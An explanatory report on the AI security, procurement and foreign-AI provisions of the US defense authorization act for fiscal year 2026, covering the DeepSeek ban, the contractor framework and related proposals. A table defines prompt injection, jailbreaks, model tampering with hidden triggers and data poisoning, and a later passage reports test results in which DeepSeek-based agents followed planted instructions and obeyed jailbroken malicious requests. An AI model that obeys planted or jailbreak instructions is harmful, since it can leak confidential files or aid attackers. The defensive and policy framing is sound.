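# Artificial intelligence security, procurement and adoption rules for the US Defense Department in the FY2026 defense authorization act

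## What is the FY2026 defense act, and why does it contain rules on AI?

The National Defense Authorization Act (NDAA) is the yearly law in which the US Congress sets policy for the Defense Department and authorizes its spending. President Donald Trump signed the act for fiscal year 2026, Public Law 119-60, on December 18, 2025. Its sections on artificial intelligence require the department to write a security policy for the AI it uses, set security rules for the contractors that build or host AI for it, remove the products of the Chinese company DeepSeek from its systems, and assess its larger AI systems against a common standard. Smaller sections create isolated test environments, pilot projects and staff training. The statute uses the name Department of Defense, but the department has also used the name Department of War since September 2025, so some official papers on the act refer to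 "DoW".

An authorization act creates or continues programs, sets rules for them and specifies a level of funding. The money comes from appropriations acts, which Congress passes separately and which can provide a different amount. The 2026 act authorizes $900.6 billion for national defense, according to *The FY26 NDAA*, the House Armed Services Committee's summary of the final text. Several of the act's AI sections order the department to create a new team or committee without providing money for it. Basumallik, Jumper and Arnold (2026), in *The NDAA*, a commentary for the Institute for Law & AI, point out that Congress gave one of these bodies no staff or budget of its own.

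Most bills fail in Congress, but the National Defense Authorization Act (NDAA) almost always passes. The Senate Armed Services Committee's summary of its draft, *Fiscal Year 2026 National Defense Authorization Act*, describes the 2026 bill as the 65th in an annual series. Presidents have vetoed the bill for six fiscal years since 1977, but a defense authorization still became law each time. Legislators who want to pass something on AI therefore try to attach it to this bill. Kraus (2026), in *Latest NDAA Supports AI Safety, Innovation, and China Decoupling*, observes that most successful federal lawmaking on AI since the release of ChatGPT in late 2022 has come through the defense bill. Before that, Congress also used the bill to restrict other technology. The act for fiscal year 2019 effectively barred the government from using equipment from the Chinese telecommunications companies Huawei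 and ZTE.

Counts of the AI sections in the 2026 act vary. The Emerging Technology Observatory (ETO) at Georgetown University lists 37 in AGORA, its public archive of AI laws, while Basumallik and colleagues put the number at nearly two dozen. Some proposals did not make it into the act. For example, lawmakers considered using the bill to override state AI laws but gave up the idea shortly before passage.

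### How the AI sections took shape

The House and Senate Armed Services Committees each draft their own version of the NDAA. *FY2026 NDAA* (2026) gives a chronology by the Congressional Research Service, Congress's nonpartisan research staff. The House committee started from H.R. 3838, a defense purchasing bill introduced in June 2025, added drafts from its seven subcommittees, and approved the result on July 15 by 55 votes to 2. The full House passed it on September 10, 231 to 196. The Senate committee approved its own draft in closed session on July 9, 26 to 1, and reported it as S. 2296 on July 15. The full Senate passed it on October 9, 77 to 20. Each committee also filed a report to accompany its bill, House Report 119-231 and Senate Report 119-39.

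Under the standard procedure, a conference committee of both chambers then reconciles the two bills. Congress skipped that step, as it had for fiscal years 2022, 2023 and 2025. Instead, leaders of the two committees negotiated a common text and released it on December 8 as an amendment to S. 1071, an unrelated bill. The House passed it two days later, 312 to 112, and published an explanatory statement in the Congressional Record the same day. The Senate passed it without changes on December 17, 77 to 20. People outside the negotiations had only two days before the House vote to examine the AI sections of a bill of some 3,000 pages.

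Much of the AI content nonetheless comes from the summer drafts. The House Armed Services Committee's *H.R. 3838*, as drafted by its subcommittee on cyber, information technologies and innovation, had five sections on AI. The Senate committee's draft supplied most of the rules on buying and assessing AI. GovWin IQ's *Which AI Provisions Made it into the Final FY 2026 NDAA?* (2026), an analysis for government contractors, compared the drafts with the final text and found that nearly all the AI provisions survived.

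| Proposal in the 2025 drafts | Origin | Outcome in the act |
|---|---|---|
| Software bill of materials for AI | House subcommittee, section 1531 | Gave way to a department-wide security policy, section 1512 |
| AI content in yearly cybersecurity training | House subcommittee, section 1512 | Survives as section 1515 |
| AI for the maintenance of ground vehicles | House subcommittee, section 1532 | Survives as section 350 |
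| Collection of biological data for AI | House subcommittee, section 1521 | Survives as section 245 |
| Up to 12 generative AI efforts | House subcommittee, section 1533 | Absent |
| Security framework for AI the department buys | Senate committee | Survives as section 1513 |
| Team to assess AI models | Senate committee | Survives as section 1533 |
| Task force on AI sandboxes | Senate committee | Survives as section 1534 |
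| AI platform to fuse missile-warning information | Senate bill | Absent |

Some section numbers changed between the House draft and the act, so 2025 commentary on the bill may cite a number that now belongs to a different section. Section 1533, for example, concerned generative AI (the kind that produces text or images) in the House draft but concerns the assessment of models in the act. GovWin IQ's comparison also wrongly marks the training rule and the section on biological data as new in December, when both were already in the House subcommittee's draft.

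The largest substantive change from the House draft was the removal of a requirement for AI software bills of materials. A software bill of materials lists the components in a program, so a buyer who learns of a flaw in one component can find every product that contains it. Section 1512 of the act has the same title as the House section, but it instead requires the department to write a policy that addresses a list of threats, including supply chain attacks. This duty is broader than the House requirement and lets the department choose how to address the threats.

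The omitted generative AI section would have allowed up to 12 efforts, according to the House subcommittee's summary, but GovWin IQ describes it as requiring between 2 and 12. GovWin IQ does not explain why this section and the Senate's missile-warning platform were omitted.

Some of what the committees announced is not in the law. The health measures listed in the House committee's summary of the act include a direction to the department to prioritize AI for the force's mental health needs. Nextgov's *NDAA includes directive for DOD to prioritize use of AI* (2025) traced this direction to the "items of special interest" in the committee's report and found no such mandate in the 3,086-page bill. Report language does not bind officials as a statute does, but they have good reason to heed it because the same committee will write next year's bill.

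### The reasons lawmakers gave

Lawmakers mostly gave reasons for the bill as a whole rather than for individual provisions. The Senate committee's summary describes the most dangerous threat environment since the Second World War, with China, Russia, Iran and North Korea working together against American influence, and lists AI first among the technologies that are changing warfare. The House committee's summary emphasizes speed. It calls the department's system for buying equipment "too slow, rigid, and bureaucratic", with new capabilities sometimes taking more than a decade to reach the troops.

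Security is another motive, though a less prominent one. The House Armed Services Committee's fact sheet on the final text, *Fostering Innovation & Technology*, describes the security policy as protection against threats unique to AI and machine learning. The policy appears under a heading about accelerating "safe, mission-driven AI adoption", which suggests that adoption was the higher priority. Some senators also seem to have wanted more orderly management. *Senate authorizers tell DOD to plan better to leverage AI* (Maher, 2025) reported that the Senate panel wanted guidance for the department's "wide array" of data and AI initiatives.

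The sources explain less about the reasons for individual sections. The Senate committee's summary says that the sandboxes should speed up workforce development and technical innovation, and that the assessment team should provide oversight by tracing where models come from while also accelerating the development of models for defense. The summary gives no reason for the contractor security framework, but the statute does. Section 1513, reproduced in AGORA's *FY2026 NDAA, Section 1513* (2025), gives the framework's purpose as mitigating risks to the department from the use of AI, and requires the Secretary of Defense to weigh those risks against the drawbacks of slowing AI development. AGORA's *FY2026 NDAA, Section 1533 ("Artificial intelligence model assessment and oversight")* (2025) similarly requires the team that evaluates models to enable their "rapid development or procurement".

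### Duties and definitions

What officials must do under each section depends on its verb. "Shall" imposes a duty, "shall consider" requires officials to consider a step but lets them decide against it, and "may" gives them a power they need not use. Section 1532, on foreign AI, uses all three. In the text that AGORA's *FY2026 NDAA, Section 1532* reproduces, the Secretary "shall require" the removal of DeepSeek's AI, "shall consider issuing" guidance on AI from a wider class of companies, and "may waive" the prohibitions case by case. Published summaries often don't distinguish between these terms.

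Even a duty worded with "shall" can leave the department some leeway. Some of the duties in section 1513 apply only "to the extent practicable" or "to the maximum extent feasible", and the section sets a date for a progress update but none for the framework itself. Sections 1512, 1513, 1533 and 1535 set no penalty if the department misses a deadline, so Congress has to rely on the reports and briefings it has ordered, letters, hearings and the next year's bill.

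The sections also define AI differently. AGORA's *FY2026 NDAA, Section 1512* (2025) uses the definition in the National Artificial Intelligence Initiative Act of 2020, which describes AI as a machine-based system that makes predictions, recommendations or decisions in pursuit of objectives that people have set. Sections 1513, 1533 and 1535 use an older definition from section 238(g) of the NDAA for fiscal year 2019. It lists five descriptions, including systems that learn from data, systems that perform tasks in unpredictable circumstances without significant human oversight, and techniques designed to approximate a cognitive task. Section 1532 combines the two definitions. The training rule in AGORA's *FY2026 NDAA, Section 1515 ("Incorporation of artificial intelligence considerations into cybersecurity training")* (2025) is a single sentence and does not define AI.

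The act also appears to contain a citation error. Section 1512 cites section 5001 of the 2020 act and section 1532 cites section 5002, yet both citations point to the same place in the US Code. These differences don't matter for a large language model, which fits every version of the definition, but they could cause trouble in borderline cases. The 2019 list covers techniques as well as whole systems, so a contractor with an older planning or scheduling tool might find that one section clearly applies and another only arguably does.

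Section 1535 required the Secretary to establish an Artificial Intelligence Futures Steering Committee of senior officials by April 1, 2026, to plan for systems more advanced than any in existence, up to artificial general intelligence. Kraus found that an earlier version of the bill defined that term but the final one did not. According to AGORA's *FY2026 NDAA, Section 1535 ("Artificial Intelligence Futures Steering Committee")* (2025), a report with a public, unclassified part is due by January 31, 2027. As of June 30, 2026, Basumallik and colleagues had found no public sign that the committee had been set up.

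### The department's own AI strategy

The officials who must carry out these sections also answer to a Secretary who wants the department to adopt AI quickly. On January 9, 2026, about three weeks after the act became law, Secretary of Defense Pete Hegseth issued an AI strategy memo that aims to make the US military an "AI-first" fighting force. The memo says that "speed wins" and that the "risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment". Alignment is the degree to which an AI system does what its users intend. The memo tells officials to weigh risks against each other as if the country were at war. It also creates a "Barrier Removal Board", which Hegseth said would target anything that slows the department's progress in AI.

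The memo cannot repeal the act, so the department must still produce the policy, the framework and the assessments that Congress required. But the act leaves most of their content to the department, so the Secretary's preferences can greatly influence it. Basumallik and colleagues expect the memo to show how the department will weigh security against delay under section 1513. Kraus thinks the assessment framework might focus less on safety than the statutory text suggests. On cybersecurity, Kraus sees Congress and the department in agreement, since Hegseth's own account of responsible AI includes using it securely.

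The act and the memo differ in degree, since the act also calls for speed in many places. Pressure to move quickly has grown since then. On June 5, 2026, a presidential memorandum gave Hegseth and the intelligence agencies 120 days to revise their purchasing procedures so that the most advanced models from several vendors are put into use quickly. The assessment framework under section 1533, however, is not due until June 2027.

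## How must the department and its contractors secure AI systems?

Section 1512 of the act requires the Secretary of Defense to write a department-wide cybersecurity policy for AI, and section 1513 requires security rules for the companies that develop, deploy, store or host AI for the department. The policy was due by June 16, 2026, 180 days after the act became law, but the contractor rules have no deadline. In July 2026 the department suspended part of the certification program that Congress wanted the contractor rules to build on.

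### The department-wide policy

The Secretary must "develop and implement" the policy in consultation with other federal agencies. In the text that AGORA reproduces, the policy must address AI-specific threats, security measures throughout a system's life cycle, the adoption of industry-recognized security frameworks, staff training in finding and mitigating weaknesses specific to AI, and standards for governing, testing, auditing and monitoring AI systems. Section 1515 separately covers the yearly cybersecurity course for all personnel.

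Section 1512 names seven threats specific to AI but does not define them. In ordinary technical usage they work as follows.

| Threat | How it works |
|---|---|
| Malicious model file ("model serialization attack") | An attacker hides code in the file that stores a trained model, and the code runs when someone loads the file. |
| Model tampering | An attacker alters a model, for example by changing its weights (the learned numbers that make it up), so that it makes errors or misbehaves when it meets a hidden trigger. |
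| Data leakage | A model or the software around it reveals sensitive information, such as documents that users gave it or records from its training data. |
| Prompt injection | An attacker plants instructions in text that the model will read, such as an email or a web page, and the model follows them. |
| Model extraction | An attacker sends a model many queries and uses the answers to build a copy. |
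| Jailbreak | A user words a request so that the model gives help its developer trained it to refuse. |
| Supply chain attack | An attacker compromises a dataset, software library or ready-made model before anyone builds it into a system. |

Established security practices, such as scanning files and checking where components come from, offer some protection against malicious files and supply chain attacks. Prompt injection and jailbreaks are harder to fix because they exploit how a model responds to language rather than a flaw in its code.

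The section does not specify particular safeguards, so the department could meet the requirement on jailbreaks with a detailed testing program or, arguably, a paragraph of general guidance.

Some summaries attribute duties to section 1512 that it does not contain. The Congressional Research Service's *Cyber and Artificial Intelligence Provisions in the FY2026 National Defense Authorization Act* (2026) lists counterfeit parts and data poisoning among the risks the section 1512 policy must address, and describes the policy as an extension of existing cybersecurity frameworks. Those details come from section 1513 and apply to the framework for AI that the department acquires.

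### The review due in August 2026

Section 1512 also orders a comprehensive review of how well the department's AI security practices work and sets August 31, 2026 as the deadline for the Secretary to report the findings to the Armed Services Committees. The report must assess current practices, identify gaps, compare the department's policies with industry frameworks, and recommend improvements. It must also examine commercial products that could defend AI systems while they run or limit the data those systems expose. The Secretary must tell Congress what further money, legal authority or legislation the department needs to carry out the policy.

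The report must cover the risks from both authorized and unauthorized AI software. An employee who pastes work documents into a public chatbot without permission creates a risk that a review of approved systems would miss. The report must also consider models from companies headquartered in or operating from "foreign countries of concern". This provision requires an assessment of those models, not their removal; the ban on DeepSeek is in section 1532.

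The report was due only eleven weeks after the policy, so even if the department met both deadlines, the review could include a good deal about its older practices but little evidence of whether the new policy worked.

### What contractors must protect

Section 1513 applies to AI systems that the department acquires and to all the components involved in developing and deploying them. In AGORA's copy of the statute, these include source code, model weights, details of the methods and algorithms, the data used in development, and the software that evaluates whether a system is trustworthy. This broad scope makes sense because a thief who copies the weights has the model without paying to train it, and an attacker who corrupts the evaluation software could make a compromised model pass its tests.

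A "covered entity" is one that has a contract "or other agreement" with the department under which it develops, deploys, stores or hosts such technology. A cloud company can therefore be a covered entity even if it has never trained a model. A contractor that only uses AI for its own office work appears to fall outside the definition.

The requirements are harder to apply to subcontractors because their agreements are usually with another contractor, not the department. In *AI Supply Chain and Security*, the law firm Freshfields nonetheless expects the requirements to extend deep into the supply chain. The department could make its direct contractors pass the terms on to their suppliers, but section 1513 does not explicitly require it to.

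The framework must cover "all relevant aspects" of security, including seven topics:

- risks to and from the department's workforce, including insider threats;
- training, from general awareness of AI security to the development of specialists;
- supply chain risks, such as counterfeit parts and data poisoning;
- tampering by adversaries;
- the theft or accidental exposure of AI systems or data;
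- the management of security, including governance, continuous monitoring and procedures for reporting incidents;
- an evaluation of commercial platforms that continuously monitor and assess AI systems.

Data poisoning means contaminating the data a model learns from. Crowell & Moring's *CMMC For AI?* (2026), a law firm's guide for contractors, explains that attackers may use it to make a model misclassify information, produce biased output or carry hidden vulnerabilities.

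### Stricter rules for the most capable models

Section 1513 requires security to be proportional to the national security or foreign policy risk if someone stole or tampered with the technology. The framework must give priority to the most highly capable AI systems, which are likely to interest attackers most. The strictest requirements for these systems must provide protection "similar to" that of national security systems, a legal category that includes government systems used for intelligence work, military command and weapons.

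The statute doesn't define "highly capable" or set the number of security levels. Where feasible, the department is to design the additional requirements for all its software, with special components for advanced AI if necessary.

A company that hosts a frontier model (one of the most capable available) for the department on its own servers is a covered entity, and so is a ten-person firm that supplies a tool for predicting when truck engines will need repair. The hosting company holds model weights that a foreign intelligence service would want to steal, so it could expect requirements close to those for national security systems. These might include isolated networks, staff vetting and tight control over who can enter the data center.

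A stolen copy of the repair tool would be of little use to an adversary. Tampering would matter more, since false predictions could keep trucks off the road. The department might therefore concentrate on protecting the maintenance data and software updates from tampering. If the department ran the tool on its own computers, the small firm should not have to meet rules written for hosting companies.

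The security a system needs also depends on how it is used. If the same firm supplied a small model that helped to identify targets, tampering could kill people, and the proportionality rule would support much stricter security. The priority for "highly capable" systems gives the department less guidance on such a model.

### How the framework would become binding

The framework alone does not bind companies. Section 1513 therefore requires the Secretary to amend the Defense Federal Acquisition Regulation Supplement (DFARS), which supplies the binding clauses in defense contracts, "or take other similar action" to make covered entities follow the framework's best practices. The Secretary could thus choose another route, although Crowell & Moring's guide says without qualification that the department will amend the DFARS, which is the most obvious option.

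The requirements must be "narrowly tailored", as far as practicable, to the technology a company handles and the tasks it performs. The Secretary must also consider their costs and benefits for the department, national security and American technological leadership, including how much they would slow AI development and deployment and how much they would reduce security risks, such as those from commercial software. Where feasible, the rules should let the department compare competing requirements openly, for instance when isolating a model more strongly would delay its users' access to updates.

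In this test, Congress did not say how much delay is too much, or require the Secretary to reject a security rule whose costs exceed its benefits. Two Secretaries could therefore follow the same procedure and write very different rules.

The section gives no date for the framework or the contract rules. Its only fixed date was June 16, 2026, when the department's progress update to the congressional defense committees was due. The framework must contain an implementation plan with timelines, milestones, funding and measures of progress, but the department sets those timelines itself. The Secretary must also seek to collaborate with industry and academia. Crowell & Moring cite the Cybersecurity Maturity Model Certification (CMMC), the department's program for checking contractors' cybersecurity, as a precedent for slow progress. The program began with a provision in the fiscal year 2020 defense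 act, and the department finalized it only in the autumn of 2025.

### The case for the rules, and the objections

Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), an advocacy group, lobbied for section 1513. ARI's *Five AI Policy Wins in the NDAA* argues that the section closes a dangerous gap, because people often overlook hardware and supply chains in AI security. ARI also expects the procurement rules to give vendors a commercial reason to build security into their products from the start. Crowell & Moring says the rules could become informal standards for the wider market because the department buys so much. Both effects depend on binding contract terms, which section 1513 leaves the department to write.

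Some critics think the act does too little about the source of the risk. In *The Good, Bad and Really Weird AI Provisions*, Toh (2025) reports that AI and safety engineering experts warn that commercial AI gives adversaries more vulnerabilities to exploit in military systems. Congress wants to reduce the risks of AI but is also pushing the department to depend on industry faster and more heavily, which Toh, a lawyer at the Brennan Center for Justice, sees as a contradiction. Toh's example is a battlefield communications system that Anduril, Palantir and other companies are building for the Army. In a memo, the Army's chief technology officer called the system a "black box" and found that the Army could not control who had access to what. The Army has since said it mitigated the problems.

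Toh also objects that section 1513 does not address the possibility that someone could reconstruct personal data from commercial models trained on it. This is partly right. The framework must deal with the exposure or theft of data, which could include an adversary's attempt to recover training records. But its stated purpose is to mitigate risks to the department, so it offers little protection to people whose data a defense or intelligence agency might reconstruct.

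Basumallik and colleagues read section 1513 as giving security at least as much weight as avoiding delay. They expect the January strategy memo to shift the balance toward speed, so they advise Congress to check that the cost-benefit analysis properly accounts for serious risks such as tampering. Their expectation is hard to test without a published framework.

Contractors have the opposite concern because they already face what Freshfields calls a "patchwork" of cybersecurity standards and certifications. A company that promises compliance without achieving it can be sued under the False Claims Act, which lets the government recover money from those who deceive it to get paid. The Justice Department settled a steady stream of these cases over cybersecurity in 2025. The burden is uneven, since Freshfields adds that companies that invested early gained an advantage over competitors.

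Lawmakers knew about the burden on contractors. Friedman (2025) reported in *Senate policy bill orders cyber framework for AI procurement* that the Senate committee's draft combined the AI framework with a report on how small businesses were coping with CMMC. In its fact sheet on the final act, the House Armed Services Committee also promises to reduce the burden on industry by harmonizing cybersecurity requirements in defense contracts.

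### The suspension of CMMC Phase II

Section 1513 requires the department to build the AI framework, "to the maximum extent feasible", as an extension of its existing cybersecurity frameworks, including CMMC. The framework should also draw on the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) 800 series, which sets out security controls and guidelines. Freshfields concluded from these provisions that the department was unlikely to abandon CMMC and would extend it to AI.

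That forecast looked much less safe by July 2026, when the department suspended Phase II of CMMC, which would have required outside assessors to confirm that contractors complied. *DoD Suspends CMMC Phase II Requirements as Reform Task Force Reviews Program* (SecurityInfoWatch, 2026) gives the planned start date as November 10. The Phase I self-assessments remain in force. Harper (2026), in *Pentagon pores over heaps of industry feedback on CMMC reform*, reports that the department will also carry out some assessments itself during the pause, using NIST Special Publication 800-171.

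A task force is reviewing the whole CMMC program. The department's request for comments drew more than 1,100 responses, and Chief Information Officer Kirsten Davies said over half the respondents favored the pause and some degree of reform. Davies thought CMMC had hit small and medium-sized businesses "inappropriately hard". Outside assessors asked how the department would now verify that contractors were following federal policy, and Davies conceded that it still had to resolve this.

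The suspension leaves section 1513 intact, so the department must still produce the framework and can still use the NIST publications. But extending CMMC to AI would be difficult before the task force decides what CMMC should become, and the words "to the maximum extent feasible" allow the department to build on something else. If it extended the program in its present form, it would have to rely largely on companies' self-assessments. That seems a weak basis for protecting the most valuable models, though a false self-assessment could expose a company to legal action.

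The reforms could also bring CMMC closer to what section 1513 requires. Davies wants to replace checks at a single point in time with continuous ones, and the section 1513 framework must already cover continuous monitoring. Davies also complained that CMMC concentrates on protecting data and neglects manufacturers' production machinery. AI poses a similar problem because a contractor can keep government documents safe and still run a model that an attacker has altered.

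### Have the required documents appeared?

The act set June 2026 deadlines for the department-wide AI security policy and the update on the contractor framework, and an August 2026 deadline for the report on the department's AI security practices. Neither section requires the department to publish these documents. The update and the report go to congressional committees, so the lack of a public copy would not prove that the department missed a deadline.

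Basumallik and colleagues reviewed the act in July, after the June deadline. They list the update on section 1513 among the key dates but do not say whether Congress received it. In a September account of the CMMC review, Harper mentions advanced AI as a source of faster attacks on contractors but does not mention a plan to add AI security requirements to the program.

### Proposals for fiscal year 2027

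While the department worked on these duties, House members proposed more specific ones for the next defense act. The cyber subcommittee's May 2026 draft of the House Armed Services Committee's *H.R. 8800—National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027* would create a central program for reporting AI incidents and vulnerabilities. *New AI Incident Reporting Program Proposed for DOD*, an analysis by the law firm Wiley Rein, calls the program the first of its kind.

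An incident would include an AI system causing unintended harm, operating outside approved safety, legal or mission limits, or seriously degrading mission performance. Near misses would also count if the system's behavior could foreseeably have caused significant harm. A designated official would sort the reports by whether they needed a local, program-level or department-wide response. In the most serious category, the department would have to write a corrective plan and confirm that any fixes were in place before continuing to use the system.

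The draft would also protect service members, civilian employees, contractors and subcontractors who report in good faith from retaliation. It would require "prompt" reporting but sets no deadline in hours or days, and it does not make clear whether contractors would have to report or would only have a protected right to. Congress would receive yearly unclassified reports from 2027 through 2031. Section 1513 already requires the contractor framework to cover procedures for reporting incidents, but it does not create a central office to look for patterns across the department.

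To speed up adoption of new models, another section of the same draft would set a goal of deploying AI systems on the department's shared platforms within 30 days of their public release. The process would include security reviews and adversarial testing.

A second proposal would revive the idea of a bill of materials for AI, a list of a system's components. The House Armed Services Committee's 2025 draft, *H.R. 3838—Streamlining Procurement for Effective Execution and Delivery*, would have applied existing rules on such lists for software to AI "to the extent practicable", but Congress dropped the idea. Bynum (2026), a House member from Oregon, went much further in *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33*. It would bar the department from awarding, renewing or extending a contract for goods or services that use AI unless the contractor first supplied the list. The contractor would also have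 to be able to deliver an updated version within 48 hours of a request.

The list would identify each model's supplier and origin, the datasets used to train it, the hardware it runs on, and what any AI agents can read, write or execute. The department could then trace a poisoned dataset to every model trained on it. But the amendment has no equivalent of section 1513's narrow tailoring, so the supplier of the truck-repair tool would have to provide the same categories of information as the company hosting a frontier model.

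Neither proposal had become law by mid-October 2026. The House Armed Services Committee approved the bill on June 4, according to Roll Call's *Fiscal 2027 NDAA approved by House Armed Services Committee* (2026). When Cooper and Burke (2026) compared the two chambers' versions in *Important Asia Provisions in the House and Senate*, the full House had passed its bill, but the Senate's had cleared only committee. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce's October 6 *Letter to Congress on the Fiscal Year 2027 National Defense Authorization Act* (2026) describes the chambers as still reconciling their texts. The incident program comes from a subcommittee draft and the bill of materials from a single member's amendment, so either could be changed or dropped in those negotiations.

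## Which foreign AI is banned, and for whom?

Section 1532 of the act bans AI developed by the Chinese company DeepSeek, its owner High Flyer or High Flyer's affiliates. The ban covers the Defense Department's systems and contractors' work for the department. For AI from other companies tied to China, Russia, Iran or North Korea, the Secretary of Defense only had to consider a ban. As of early December 2026, no such ban appears to be public, so section 1532 does not seem to stop a contractor from using, for example, Alibaba's Qwen models on a defense contract.

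### The ban on DeepSeek and High Flyer

High Flyer is a hedge fund based in Hangzhou, according to Inside Global Tech's *U.S. Federal and State Governments Moving Quickly to Restrict Use of DeepSeek* (2025). In the text that AGORA reproduces, the Secretary had 30 days from enactment, until January 17, 2026, to require the removal of the banned AI from the department's systems and devices. The section sets no deadline for completing the removal.

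The ban on contractors took effect by the same date and does not depend on an order. During a defense contract, the contractor may not use the banned AI "with respect to the performance" of that contract. The section makes no exception for small contracts, commercial products or contractors who did not know which model a tool contained. It does not mention subcontractors, but Freshfields advises them to expect certification requirements too.

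The ban depends on who developed the AI, regardless of who sells it or where it runs. It covers "any" AI that DeepSeek develops, so it includes the model DeepSeek released in April 2026. It also covers AI from any entity that High Flyer owns, funds or supports, or in which High Flyer directly or indirectly holds at least a 20 percent stake.

The 20 percent threshold matters mainly where High Flyer bought its shares from an earlier investor and gave the company no money itself. If High Flyer invested in a start-up in return for 5 percent of its shares, the ban would still apply, because the start-up would be "funded by" High Flyer.

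The section has no formula for calculating indirect stakes. If High Flyer owned half of a holding company that owned 40 percent of an AI developer, for example, multiplying the two stakes would give exactly 20 percent, but the section does not prescribe that method. It also does not define "supported by", which could cover anything from a loan of computing power to a joint research project. A contractor would struggle to find such links in public records.

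The act has a separate rule for intelligence agencies. AGORA's *National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2026, Section 6604* gives the Director of National Intelligence 60 days to write standards requiring the removal of "the DeepSeek application" and its successors from those agencies' national security systems, including systems that contractors run. This wording is narrower than section 1532's because it does not mention High Flyer or DeepSeek's AI in general.

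### Other foreign AI

The Secretary also had until January 17 to "consider issuing" department-wide guidance to remove AI from a wider group of companies. A company belongs to this group if it produces or provides AI models or applications and meets any one of four tests:

- it is domiciled in China, Russia, Iran or North Korea;
- the Secretary has determined that one of those countries owns, controls or influences it without adequate safeguards;
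- it is on the Consolidated Screening List, a Commerce Department compilation of companies and people under US trade restrictions;
- it is on the 1260H list, the Defense Department's list of Chinese military companies operating in the United States.

Contractors would have to stop using a company's AI on defense contracts only if the company meets a test and the Secretary then determines that the AI poses a risk to national security and issues the guidance. After considering the question, the Secretary could decide not to issue guidance and would not have to explain that decision to Congress.

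The two lists add little for a company based in China, because being based there is enough for the ban to apply. They matter more for companies elsewhere, such as a developer that started in China and moved to Singapore. The lists can lag behind what officials know. Reuters' *US holds off blacklisting China's DeepSeek, more than 100 firms* reported in June 2026 that an interagency committee had approved DeepSeek for the Entity List, a trade blacklist, in 2025. The Commerce Department had not published the listing and had added no companies to the list since October.

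Several published summaries present the optional guidance as an automatic ban. WilmerHale's *What the NDAA Means for AI and Cybersecurity* says that section 1532 bars both the department and its contractors from using AI from the four countries. The Congressional Research Service makes the same mistake about the department's use. Freshfields lists all these companies under "Covered AI", a term the statute reserves for AI from DeepSeek, High Flyer and High Flyer's affiliates. Kraus and Crowell & Moring's *The FY 2026 National Defense Authorization Act* (2025) correctly say that the Secretary need only consider guidance. A contractor relying on a mistaken summary might remove a Chinese model from its products when section 1532 does not require it.

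### How the section applies in practice

| A contractor uses... | Under section 1532 |
|---|---|
| DeepSeek's weights, offline on its own server, for a defense contract | Banned |
| DeepSeek for work unrelated to any defense contract | Allowed |
| A US company's model, fine-tuned from DeepSeek, for a defense contract | Unclear |
| Alibaba's Qwen or Moonshot's Kimi for a defense contract | Allowed unless the Secretary issues guidance |

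DeepSeek publishes the weights of its models, so a contractor can download one and run it without sending any data to China. The ban still applies because DeepSeek developed the model.

A contractor may use DeepSeek for unrelated work, such as advertising a civilian product, but it could be hard to tell which work is unrelated. For example, a company's programmers might use DeepSeek to write code for a commercial product, and the company might later reuse that code in a weapon. The ban covers the use of AI in performing the contract, so it probably would not apply to code that already existed. The company would have a weaker case if it had planned the reuse while it held the defense contract.

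Fine-tuning means training an existing model further on new data. A contractor that uses a fine-tuned DeepSeek model is arguably still using DeepSeek's AI, because DeepSeek built most of the model. The argument against a ban is that the model now has a different developer. The section covers "successor" AI only if DeepSeek, High Flyer or one of its affiliates developed it. A 2025 Senate bill, *A bill to prohibit the use of DeepSeek by the executive agencies* (Congress Docket), similarly limited successors to products from High Flyer or entities it owned.

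The case for a ban seems stronger when a DeepSeek model has only been lightly fine-tuned, since otherwise anyone could escape the law with a few hours of extra training. The case is weaker for a model that a US company trained from scratch on DeepSeek's answers, because that model contains none of DeepSeek's weights. The section's definition of AI also includes techniques, so on a literal reading the section could ban a US model trained with a method that DeepSeek invented, though Congress is unlikely to have intended that.

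Alibaba and Moonshot are Chinese companies, so the Secretary could issue guidance against both. Alibaba is also on the 1260H list, and the fiscal year 2024 defense act bars the department from contracting with listed companies (Department of Defense, 2026). In July a court temporarily exempted Alibaba from a related rule about lobbyists, but the department has told contracting officers in a memo to treat it as a Chinese military company for all other purposes (*Class Deviation—Revolutionary Federal Acquisition Regulation (FAR) Overhaul Part 40*, 2026). The department therefore cannot buy Qwen from Alibaba. The situation differs when a contractor downloads Qwen's free weights, because the department then has no contract with Alibaba.

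### Waivers

The Secretary can waive the bans case by case if a waiver is necessary for one of four purposes:

- scientifically valid research;
- evaluation, training, testing or other analysis needed for national security;
- counterterrorism, counterintelligence or other operational military activities that support national security;
- "mission critical functions", which the section does not define.

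Some of these exceptions are easy to justify. For example, the department's testers may need to run DeepSeek's models to learn what an adversary could do with them. But the exception for mission-critical functions could cover a lot of ordinary military work.

When granting a waiver, the Secretary must take the steps the Secretary considers necessary to reduce the risks. The section sets no time limit on waivers and does not require the Secretary to report them to Congress, so members may have to ask whether any exist for DeepSeek. The rules on Chinese telecommunications equipment in nuclear and homeland defense missions are much stricter. The Department of Defense memo limits those waivers to one year, and the Secretary must certify to Congress that safeguards are in place and that removal is under way.

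### The evidence against DeepSeek

Section 1532 gives no reasons for singling out DeepSeek, but the Department of Homeland Security gave some when it banned the company's products from civilian agencies in 2026. According to *DHS to ban DeepSeek from federal civilian agencies* (Johnson, 2026), Homeland Security Secretary Markwayne Mullin wrote that DeepSeek stores data on servers in China, where the government has wide power to demand it from companies. Mullin also warned that DeepSeek's own service collects personal information, and that users' prompts could pass sensitive data to Beijing. Johnson notes that some of these privacy concerns could apply to other Chinese models and to American ones.

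Before Congress passed the act, the House Select Committee on the Chinese Communist Party concluded in *DeepSeek Unmasked* (2025) that DeepSeek sends Americans' data to China through infrastructure linked to China Mobile. The US government has designated China Mobile, which is state-owned, a Chinese military company. The committee also found that DeepSeek's chatbot alters or suppresses answers on politically sensitive topics to suit the Chinese government.

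Government tests found problems in DeepSeek's models as well as its service. In September 2025, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, a testing body within NIST, published *Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models*, which compared three DeepSeek models with leading American ones. In prompt injection tests, AI agents built on DeepSeek's most secure model were on average 12 times as likely to follow planted instructions as agents built on the American models. With a common jailbreak, the same DeepSeek model complied with 94 percent of overtly malicious requests, compared with 8 percent for the American models. DeepSeek's models also repeated four times as many misleading Chinese government narratives as the American models did.

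The prompt injection result is probably the most important for the department, because an attacker could trick an agent into sending out confidential files even if the model ran on an American server. But concerns about data storage in China do not apply to a model running offline. These tests predate the model DeepSeek released in April 2026, so they cannot show whether it has the same weaknesses.

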